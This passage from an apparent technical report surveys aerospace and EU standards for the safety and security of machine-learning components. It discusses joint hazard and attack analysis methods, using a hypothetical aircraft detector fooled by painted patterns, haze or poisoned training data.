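European space contracts often draw on standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a collaboration between ESA, national agencies and industry associations. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) contains guidelines rather than requirements, so it is binding only if a contract makes it so. ECSS acknowledges that its ordinary software quality requirements suit deterministic control programs and cannot be used to verify learned components for critical applications. For now, each project has to define its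 own standards.

ECSS grades software from A to D by the consequences of failure, much like aviation's DALs, and the handbook covers every category except A. Software whose failure could kill someone is in category A if nothing else would prevent the harm, and in category B if separate hardware, other software or an operating procedure would. Software whose failure would lose the mission without endangering people is normally no higher than category B. The handbook therefore covers a network whose failure could end an unmanned science mission, whereas the draft aviation standard covers nothing more critical than DAL C. ECSS also lets a backup lower a learned component's category, which EASA does not allow.

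In return, ECSS relies heavily on the backup, a "safety cage" of conventional software or hardware that surrounds the network and can block or replace its output, as in Simplex. In one example, a lunar lander's network estimates the height at which to fire the engines. Firing too late causes a crash, while firing too early mostly wastes fuel. A classical algorithm estimates the height in parallel, and when the two disagree, a referee function gives the classical algorithm more weight as the lander approaches the surface. ECSS advises against using one learned component to compensate for another.

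In a second example, a network estimates the distance to another satellite during a rendezvous. A Kalman filter, which combines predicted motion with measurements, calculates the interval in which each estimate should fall. Checking estimates against this interval would catch a sudden jump, whether a reflection or an altered image caused it. An attacker who increases the error by 10 centimetres with each image is harder to catch. If the filter takes its measurements from the network, it may follow the false estimates, which are wrong by 10 metres after 100 images. An independent rangefinder would expose the drift, but ECSS does not specify where the filter gets its measurements.

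The ECSS handbook covers adversarial testing in a single paragraph. In it, ECSS lists poisoning, evasion and model theft, advises developers to assess how feasible each attack is for their application, and says further detail is out of scope. ECSS suggests defences including gradient masking and defensive distillation, but researchers had broken defences of both kinds by 2018, six years before the handbook's publication.

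The ECSS handbook's failure analysis assumes that nothing relevant to safety happens during training, which in effect leaves out data poisoning. The handbook also suggests using bit-flip attacks to simulate the effect of radiation on a network's weights. Because chosen flips do much more damage than random ones, these attacks give useful evidence about the damage an attacker could do but a far too pessimistic estimate of reliability in orbit. Developers also need to test random flips.

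A binding standard may follow. ECSS (2025) lists a standard on machine-learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, in its chart of documents, although this listing does not prove that the standard is in force. An ESA project on verification methods, with test cases in satellite telemetry, camera-based navigation and Earth observation, is also meant to help extend the handbook towards an industry-wide standard. Honvault (2023) reported that public reviews had closed on both the machine-learning handbook and a separate draft standard for security in space systems, so ECSS has been working on the two subjects in parallel, much as the aviation committees have.

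### NASA's software requirements

NASA's main software rules, NPR 7150.2D, bind its projects. They took effect in March 2022 and are due to expire in March 2027 (NASA, 2022). NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) supports them by aiming to ensure that software meets its requirements, is safe and is secure. The standard covers software made by or for NASA, but it binds contractors only as far as their contracts say. A project can adapt the requirements if the responsible technical authority approves.

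The requirements also apply to learned components, and NASA explains how in a handbook topic, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*. It recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical roles unless the appropriate authority approves a documented safety case. NASA believes there is not yet a provable way to certify machine learning for these roles, but a project may still use it if the project can justify the choice and has a vetted plan for developing, training and testing the component.

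NASA normally requires full modified condition/decision coverage for safety-critical software. It accepts that traditional code coverage does not apply to neural networks, and instead wants developers to show that each component of the network affects the output. Like neuron coverage, this evidence does not show that the effect is correct.

The topic covers both ordinary failure and attack. For ordinary failure, projects should set thresholds for drift in the input data and decide in advance when to retrain. For attack, they should consider poisoned models, adversarial inputs and compromised weights, sign their files cryptographically, and have testers attack the system. However, most of the detailed security advice concerns generative AI, with examples such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text a language model reads), so it would give a team with a docking camera little help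 in choosing attacks to test.

Most of these expectations also use "should", which in NASA's own standard marks a recommended practice, while "shall" marks a requirement. The specific advice on learned components is therefore weaker than the general software rules behind it. NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) gives a short example of safeguards that address both concerns: configuration control and security measures protect training data from corruption and malicious manipulation.

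### Security guidance for satellites

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published voluntary cybersecurity guidance for satellites, including a 2022 report on ground stations and a 2023 introduction for commercial operators. Both apply its general Cybersecurity Framework, in which an operator identifies what needs protection, protects it, detects attacks, responds and recovers. An operator could use them to protect a neural network's weights file like any other critical software, but they do not help determine whether the network itself can be fooled.

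NIST updated its general taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025 (NIST, 2025). The taxonomy covers evasion, data poisoning and privacy attacks and is meant to give researchers and developers a common vocabulary. It is not specific to space, so a satellite operator has to work out which attacks are possible in orbit.

SPARTA, a public catalogue that The Aerospace Corporation launched in 2022, covers part of this gap by listing techniques for attacking spacecraft and countermeasures against them. The techniques include poisoning the training data of an on-board learned component and spoofing sensor data. The countermeasures include protecting the integrity of training data. Like the threat analysis by Thummala and colleagues, SPARTA describes possible attacks but does not measure how often they would succeed.

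| Document | Unreliable learning | Deliberate attack | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECSS handbook | Main subject | One paragraph on adversarial testing | Only if a contract says so |
| NASA's software rules and standard | General software requirements | General security requirements | On NASA projects, and on contractors through contracts |
| NASA's AI handbook topic | Yes | Yes, mostly for generative AI | No |
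| NIST satellite guidance | No | Conventional cyberattacks | No |
| NIST attack taxonomy | No | Attacks on machine learning in general | No |
| SPARTA | No | Attacks on spacecraft, including data poisoning | No |

A satellite customer could combine requirements from several of these documents in one contract. For a neural network used for docking, it might require a safety cage from the ECSS handbook, drift limits and signed weights from NASA's, and tests against the evasion attacks in NIST's taxonomy. None of the documents gives a pass mark for the attack tests, so the customer would have to set one.

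### The proposed EU Space Act

The European Union may soon make some security measures compulsory for satellites. The European Commission sent its proposal for an EU Space Act to the Council and Parliament in June 2025. According to the International Bar Association's *EU Space Act*, the law would set common requirements for safety, cybersecurity and resilience, and the long-term sustainability of space operations.

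The proposed EU Space Act is not close to taking effect. On 29 May 2026, EU ministers decided that the text was not ready for adoption and passed it to the Irish presidency, which runs the Council's meetings in the second half of the year, according to de Selding's *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back*. The disputes concern national control over military systems, satellites with both civil and military uses, and operators from outside the EU. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) also lists the overall governance arrangements as unresolved. The EU's space commissioner hoped for an agreement by the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act*, but the Commission's proposal would not apply until 2030.

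The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council wants to remove international organisations from the Act's direct obligations and rely on separate agreements with them. This would matter for learned components because ESA, which has flown some of Europe's first in orbit, is such an organisation. The Council's text would also exclude companies that provide collision-avoidance services, so a commercial satellite operator might have a legal duty to protect its systems while the company that warns it about collisions would have none under the Act.

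### Articles 15 and 108 of the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which is already law, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life (Article 15). Paragraph 4 covers robustness against errors, faults and inconsistencies, including through backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components used in training), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws.

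In this article of the Act, "robustness" therefore mostly means coping with accidents, and resistance to attack falls under cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" mainly to mean resistance to attack. A provider must tell customers what level of each quality the system has reached in tests, but the Act sets no numerical minimum for any.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives new dates for the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in products that certain other EU laws regulate.

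Article 15 does not apply directly to an aircraft manufacturer on either date. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety regulation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, "into account" when it writes detailed aviation rules about AI safety components. The manufacturer then follows those aviation rules, for which EASA has proposed NPA 2025-07 as a first step. Taking the requirements into account is a weaker obligation than applying them, so the aviation rules could cover accuracy and robustness first and cybersecurity later or elsewhere.

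Most spacecraft seem to fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The product laws that make an AI component high-risk under the Act do not include space law. The Act also covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but a recital links that phrase to a list in another EU law, which lists space separately from digital infrastructure. A communications satellite might qualify as part of a public network, but a Mars lander would not. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes or developed solely for scientific research.

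### Two European security standards

Article 15 gives little detail on how to test for attacks. The details come from standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it can presume that they meet the part of the Act it covers.

CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282) covers only paragraph 5 of Article 15. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. It has separate clauses on the kinds of attack that the paragraph names, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. Testers must state what they assume the attacker knows, which is an improvement on test reports that only call a network robust.

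The draft's definitions apply fairly well to the aircraft detector. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A painted pattern may not count, because it changes some pixels a great deal. But the draft also covers "model evasion", in which an attacker alters correct behaviour on specific inputs. This description fits the painted aircraft and does not require anyone to break into a computer. The definition of an adversarial example does not mention an attacker, so a little sensor noise could also satisfy it.

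ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published EN 304 223 in December 2025. It is based on a British government code of practice and sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to disposal.

| | prEN 18282 | ETSI EN 304 223 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Draft | Published |
| Main purpose | Meeting Article 15(5) | Baseline security for AI systems in general |
| Legal effect | Presumed compliance, if the Commission cites it | None under the AI Act |
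| Conventional cybersecurity | Left to other standards | Included |
| Ordinary failure | Left to other standards | Monitoring for data drift |

The ETSI standard is broader but less specific about attacks on models. Its monitoring principle is useful for both drift and poisoning, because operators have to look for unexpected behaviour from either cause. By contrast, CEN-CENELEC limits its draft to AI-specific security and intends it for use with other standards. A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness.

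This division could cause problems even if both CEN-CENELEC drafts are good. Suppose a provider tests a detector's accuracy in fog, and the detector passes. The security team then finds that it is easy to attack and retrains it on attacked images, which can make it less accurate in fog. The provider now has a passing accuracy report for the old weights and a passing security report for the new ones, but no evidence that a single network meets both requirements. Article 15 requires the same system to meet both, so the provider should repeat the accuracy tests after every security change and record which weights each result describes.

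(A provider outside the high-risk rules, such as a satellite manufacturer, may follow prEN 18282 voluntarily. It would gain a test method but no legal presumption.)

### How carmakers divide the work

The AI Act treats cars much as it treats aircraft, by amending the laws on vehicle approval. A separate standard, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including systematic errors, random hardware faults and outputs that are not good enough for the task. Another, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), covers cybersecurity. Neither standard is law, but a United Nations regulation requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity to get a vehicle approved, and they commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they do. No comparable regulation supports ISO/PAS 8800.

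ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/SAE 21434 are better connected than their counterparts in aviation. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, which requires manufacturers to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity staff. ISO/SAE 21434 bases its ratings of physical harm on ISO 26262's severity classes, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

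If a neural network processing a car's camera images misses a stop sign with a sticker on it, safety engineers would treat the miss as an inadequate output and collect images of dirty, damaged and partly covered signs. Security engineers would rate the possible crash as severe, on the same severity scale that safety engineers use, and then judge how easy the attack is. They would probably rate it as highly feasible, because a sticker that works on many cars is cheap and needs no access to any of them. The shared scale ensures that both teams take the crash equally seriously, but it does not determine who has to test the stickers. Because ISO/SAE 21434 covers the vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, a security team could still argue that a sticker on a road sign is outside its remit.

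## Joint analysis and the division of work

The safety and security teams may each leave an attack like the painted aircraft to the other. Engineers can avoid this by analysing accidents and attacks together. They can use STPA-Sec (a form of hazard analysis), a tree diagram that combines failures with attacks, or an assurance case with a branch for each.

### STPA-Sec

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control rather than a chain of component failures. Young and Leveson extended it to security as STPA-Sec, which focuses on controlling a system's vulnerabilities rather than avoiding particular threats, according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020).

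Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft too close to other objects, which is also the main hazard for the aircraft detector. Engineers then draw the control loop. In the advisory version, the camera sends images to the network, the tracker converts the network's boxes into tracks, the pilot reads the tracks and turns the aircraft, and the turn changes the camera's view.

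Next, the engineers ask how each action in the loop could be unsafe. The pilot might not turn, might turn when there is nothing to avoid, might turn too late, or might stop turning too soon. Finally, they ask what could cause each of these. For example, the pilot might not turn because the display is empty, which could be due to haze, an unfamiliar air taxi, a painted pattern or poisoned training images.

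This order suits the case of the painted aircraft, because engineers who work back from the empty display reach the paint without having to decide first whether it is an electronic interaction. They can also write one requirement that covers several causes. For example, they could require the display to distinguish a clear sky from one that the detector cannot assess. That would help with haze, but not with a pattern that makes the detector give a wrong result with high confidence. In that case, the pilot needs a second source of information, such as radar.

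Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017), in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, make a similar argument about any computer system that controls physical equipment. They consider its security primarily a safety problem, and complain that engineers usually treat it as ordinary computer security and often add protections too late.

STPA-Sec lists scenarios without probabilities and cannot show whether a particular pattern will fool the network. The list also depends on who takes part, since a team without a machine-learning engineer may overlook poisoned images. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a variant called DeepSTPA that covers failures in the machine-learning life cycle. The method takes a lot of expert time, which *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* considers unsuitable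 for rapid development. This matters less in aviation, where approval is slow anyway. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that aviation engineers have already used STPA-Sec.

### A tree of failures and attacks

An attack–fault tree adds an attacker's actions to an ordinary fault tree. An AND gate requires all its inputs, and an OR gate requires only one. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives the example of a bank robber who needs both a disabled alarm and an open vault. The robber can hack the alarm or cut the power, but the power may also fail by accident. The robber can crack the vault or find that somebody left it open.

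For the aircraft detector, the event at the top of the tree could be an encounter in which the pilot receives neither a track nor a warning. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the detector misses the other aircraft in one encounter in 1,000, and a runtime monitor overlooked 1% of bad outputs in separate tests. If the two fail independently, they both fail in

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

of encounters. Now suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 the other aircraft carries a pattern designed to hide it, and that the pattern defeats both the detector and the monitor half the time. The attack branch adds

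10⁻⁴ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

The total is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so attacks cause five out of six of the dangerous misses although they are rare.

The manufacturer might add a third channel that fails in 1% of cases, independently of the other two in normal use.

| Design | Ordinary failures | Attacks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector and monitor | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| With a second camera network that the same pattern always defeats | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
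| With a radar that the pattern does not affect | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

A safety team that left out the attack branch would report that either the second camera network or the radar reduces the total by a factor of 100. With the attack included, the radar still does, but the second camera network reduces the total by only about a sixth.

Haze can have the same effect as an attack. If a tenth of the detector's misses happen in haze, and the monitor fails to flag half of those, haze alone contributes 10⁻³ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers can find both problems by looking for a single cause that disables several channels.

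In *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025) applied a tree of this kind to a cloud-based ground station service from the Argentine company Ascentio Technologies. The top event was a failure to send commands or receive satellite data correctly. They listed 22 minimal cut sets, which are combinations of events that cause the top event but no longer do so if any one event is removed, and matched them to possible defences. One defence removed ten of the cut sets, and six had no defence.

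The case study shows that engineers can use such a tree without probabilities, for example to find gaps in protection. It is weaker evidence that accidents and attacks need to be analysed together. Soltani and colleagues highlight a cut set that combines a stolen password and user name with an event labelled HE, presumably human error. But they also list HE as a cut set by itself, so unless the label has two meanings, the longer cut set is not minimal under their definition. Their tree contains no learned component. They also cite a 2023 survey that found few large case studies and no model that precisely represents how safety and security interact.

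### How often do attacks happen?

The calculation treats the frequency of attacks as if it were a failure rate. If attacks occur in one encounter in a million instead of one in 10,000, the total falls to 1.05 × 10⁻⁵. If they occur in one in 100, it rises to 5 × 10⁻³. The total thus varies by a factor of almost 500 depending on the attack frequency, which nobody can measure in advance.

The frequency of attacks also changes over time, as the rise in GPS interference in Latvia shows. Unlike haze, attackers react to the design. They may give up if the manufacturer adds a radar, or try more often after somebody publishes an attack pattern that works.

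The tree remains useful if engineers work backwards to find how frequent attacks must be to contribute as much as ordinary failures. That frequency is 10⁻⁵ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one encounter in 50,000. The engineers then only have to judge whether attacks could become more common than that. They can estimate the pattern's success rate, here 50%, by attacking the finished system, although a more skilled attacker may succeed more often.

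Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg avoids attack frequencies by giving each accidental failure a probability and each attack step a cost. In his example, a system has two components, and disabling either shuts the system down. To disable a component, the attacker needs an accidental failure with a probability of 0.5 and an attack that costs 10 units. An attacker who must choose which components to attack in advance can spend 10 units for a 50% chance of success or 20 for a 75% chance. An attacker who can first see which components have failed gets the 75% chance for at most 10 units, and 7.5 on average.

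The owner of a painted aircraft can similarly choose when to fly based on the weather. Suppose haze is present in 10% of encounters, and the pattern works 95% of the time in haze and 45% of the time otherwise. Its average success rate is 50%, as in the tree, but an attacker who flies only in haze succeeds 95% of the time.

The effort an attack requires can also change, since the first pattern may take months to design but later ones need only paint. Security methods often use grades such as low, medium and high, which are no more precise than the evidence allows. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg describes an earlier method that gives each minimal cut set both a probability for safety and a grade for security. For the aircraft detector, the result might be "10⁻⁵ per encounter from ordinary failures, and vulnerable to a moderately skilled attacker". The two parts cannot be added together, so someone still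 has to decide whether both are acceptable.

### A joint assurance case

An assurance case can keep the two kinds of evidence separate and still connect the arguments that depend on them.

| | Safety branch | Security branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | In ordinary traffic, the system misses at most one aircraft in 100,000 encounters without warning the pilot | An attacker without the weights cannot hide an aircraft while the pilot still has time to turn |
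| Main evidence | Tests under the operational profile | Attacks on the finished system by people who know its defences |
| Needed from the other branch | Nobody has altered the weights or training images | How severe a missed aircraft is, and how early the pilot needs to see it |

The last row shows the main advantage of a joint case. A separate safety case might assume that the weights in flight are the ones the developer tested. In a joint case, that assumption becomes a claim in the security branch, and a security engineer has to support it, perhaps with a signature check.

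Drawing up the safety branch also shows that the figure of 10⁻⁵ is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor fails to flag at most 1% of the detector's real misses, engineers need about 300 such misses, and the monitor must flag them all. If the detector misses one aircraft in 1,000 encounters, that takes about 300,000 encounters. Testing the complete system for 10⁻⁵ takes the same number, so testing the parts separately reduces the number of encounters only if the engineers use artificially damaged images. Those may be easier to flag than real misses, in which case the calculation again depends on independence.

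A joint case can still be wrong if the evidence is weak or if nobody thinks of a particular attack. There is also little published experience to follow. The machine-learning examples in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) include braking for pedestrians and predicting the paths of other road users, but none involve aircraft. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), a thesis, also looks at the needs of the car industry.

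### Conflicting requirements

Analysing accidents and attacks together does not remove conflicts between safety and security, but engineers may find them before the aircraft enters service.

Security engineers want to fix a weakness quickly, before anyone exploits it. Safety engineers want to test the changed system first, and the authority may have to approve it again. If someone publishes a pattern that hides aircraft, the security team may want to retrain the detector within days. But retraining restarts the count of failure-free hours, and the example fleet needs five weeks to support even a claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour.

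The tree can help with this decision. Suppose publication makes attacks ten times as common, which raises the total to 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, and retraining would halve the pattern's success rate. Retraining would then reduce the total unless it made the detector miss more than 26 times as many aircraft in ordinary use. A short test could rule out an increase that large, but an authority could reasonably object that the estimate depends on a guessed attack frequency. For the advisory version, the airline could also switch the detector off until the tests are complete and tell pilots to rely on their eyes.

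Disclosure causes another conflict, because airlines share information about failures so that others can avoid them, but attackers can use the same information. If a detector mistakes traffic cones for helicopters, pilots need to know about the false alarms, but anyone who reads a warning that mentions the cones learns how to cause them. The manufacturer could tell pilots that objects on the ground may appear as traffic and give the details only to the authority and the engineers working on the correction. This works less well when other manufacturers use similar training data, because their detectors may have the same weakness and they would not have the details needed to correct it.

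Security staff often isolate a computer when they suspect an intruder, but in flight that could remove a function the aircraft needs. If the signature check on the detector's weights fails before departure, the aircraft can stay on the ground. If the check fails during a fully autonomous flight, switching off the detector is hazardous when another aircraft is on a collision course. It might be safer to keep using the detector, rely less on its output and land soon. The safety and security teams need to agree on the response beforehand.

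### Separate teams or one team

A manufacturer can keep separate safety and security teams and require them to exchange information at fixed points. For the aircraft detector, these could be:

- when the safety team finishes the list of failure conditions, so that the security team can look for ways to cause them;
- before training, so that both teams can check where the images came from and who could have changed them;
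- when the developer fixes the weights, so that both teams test the same network;
- after every unexplained failure in service, before anyone classifies it as an accident or an attack.

This arrangement fits existing standards and preserves an independent check, because the people who approve a safety argument did not write the security argument. However, an exchange covers only what is on the agenda. If the list of failure conditions includes "detection lost" without mentioning other aircraft's paint, a security engineer may look only for ways to break into the computer.

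An integrated team is more likely to notice the paint, because someone who knows how the network fails works alongside someone who thinks about attackers. It can also settle conflicts sooner, such as the retraining decision. But it may have only one security specialist, whom the others can outvote, and its members may share a mistaken assumption that no one challenges. Separate teams with good exchange points seem more practical for a large aircraft manufacturer, which already has both departments. A small drone company may have one person doing both jobs anyway.

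The available studies do not test these arguments. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a machine-learning developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Depending on the organisation's size, the two roles belonged to separate teams, one team or one person. The researchers did not compare how well these arrangements worked, and they excluded accidental failures.

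Their results do show how security can end up being nobody's responsibility. Many security analysts expected widely used machine-learning software to resist attack already, and some organisations that bought machine learning as a service left the problem to the supplier. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Most lacked suitable tools, though the paper gives the figure as 25 of 28 in its introduction and 22 of 25 in its results. Ten chose data poisoning as the attack that would harm them most and none chose a physical adversarial example, but none of these organisations made anything like a car or a drone.

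### Accidents that look like attacks

Practitioners often do not separate the problems the way the standards do. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on 15 interviews, found that participants did not distinguish attacks on machine learning from ordinary computer security. Of the 13 who mentioned any defence, all named a conventional one, such as passwords or encryption, and eight also named one specific to machine learning.

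*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 practitioners. Twenty-four said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described what the researchers classified as an attack on machine learning. Two of those five described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. Another participant described what looked like poisoning but came from a badly configured filter.

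Deliberate sabotage can also be mistaken for an accident. One survey participant reported that workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. A safety team that found the wrong labels might easily attribute them to carelessness. These cases support reviewing incidents jointly before assigning them to a team, although the survey covered many industries and relied on short written answers.

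These studies are several years old, and awareness has probably grown since. A later paper, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all six attacks it considered were possible in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers have more access than companies give them. It also found that participants' knowledge of AI security had no influence on the access their companies allowed. Training engineers about attacks may not be enough unless someone also has the authority to restrict access.

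The newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. A background in security was associated with more concern about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and 0.035 for the two measures of security background). A background in machine learning had no significant link to concern (p = 0.101 and 0.056), but the survey could easily have missed a real one because it was so small and ten of the respondents had worked in machine learning.

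*Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024) reports on seven interview sessions at six European companies in the car and medical industries. The companies often did not recognise which of their documents counted as security evidence and did not manage that evidence across the organisation. Many other companies the researchers approached replied that nobody was working on the subject yet, so the six were probably ahead of most. A joint assurance case would be difficult at such a company, because the security branch of the case needs records that no one has collected.

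### Evidence from aviation and space

*Security Challenges of Complex Space Applications* (Paulik, 2024) comes closest to aerospace practice. Paulik interviewed five experts from space and aeronautics organisations about the security of their software supply chains, but did not ask specifically about machine learning. The experts' main concerns were checking software from suppliers, checking that nobody had changed it after installation, single points of failure, and tampering with data by trusted partners.

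Two of these concerns apply directly to the aircraft detector. A trusted partner could poison the training images, and a supplier could deliver altered weights. All three experts who raised the first concern said their organisations lacked the right tools to deal with it. A digital signature would help with the second, but the experts told Paulik that European software companies in the supply chain had no common system for issuing and checking signatures. Paulik acknowledges that five people cannot represent the industry, but the lack of a common signature system is a fact about the supply chain that does not depend much on the sample size.

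The National Academies committee describes a different division, between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. It found "minimal interaction" between them and called for joint work in conferences, standards bodies and universities. Machine-learning researchers tend to look for general methods that work in many environments, and often use data collected for another purpose. Safety engineers define the environment first and then show that the system is safe in it. These findings are the committee's expert judgement, not survey results, and they do not cover security teams.

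It does suggest that the aircraft detector needs three groups rather than two, made up of machine-learning, safety and security engineers, and that even their measures differ. Mohseni and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system and dependability as a property of one unit, such as the network, while security concerns both. A machine-learning engineer may report that the network's error rate has halved, but the safety engineer still needs to know whether the tracker and monitor work with the new pattern of errors, and the security engineer whether the same paint attack works.

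No published study seems to compare separate and integrated teams working on a learned component for an aircraft or spacecraft. Confidentiality is one likely reason, since Paulik had to promise his experts anonymity so they could speak freely. A researcher could run a trial without company secrets by giving several groups of engineers the same public description of the aircraft detector. Some groups would work as one team, and others would exchange information at fixed points. The researcher would then count how many groups identified the painted aircraft, the poisoned images and the haze, and how many assigned someone to deal with each.
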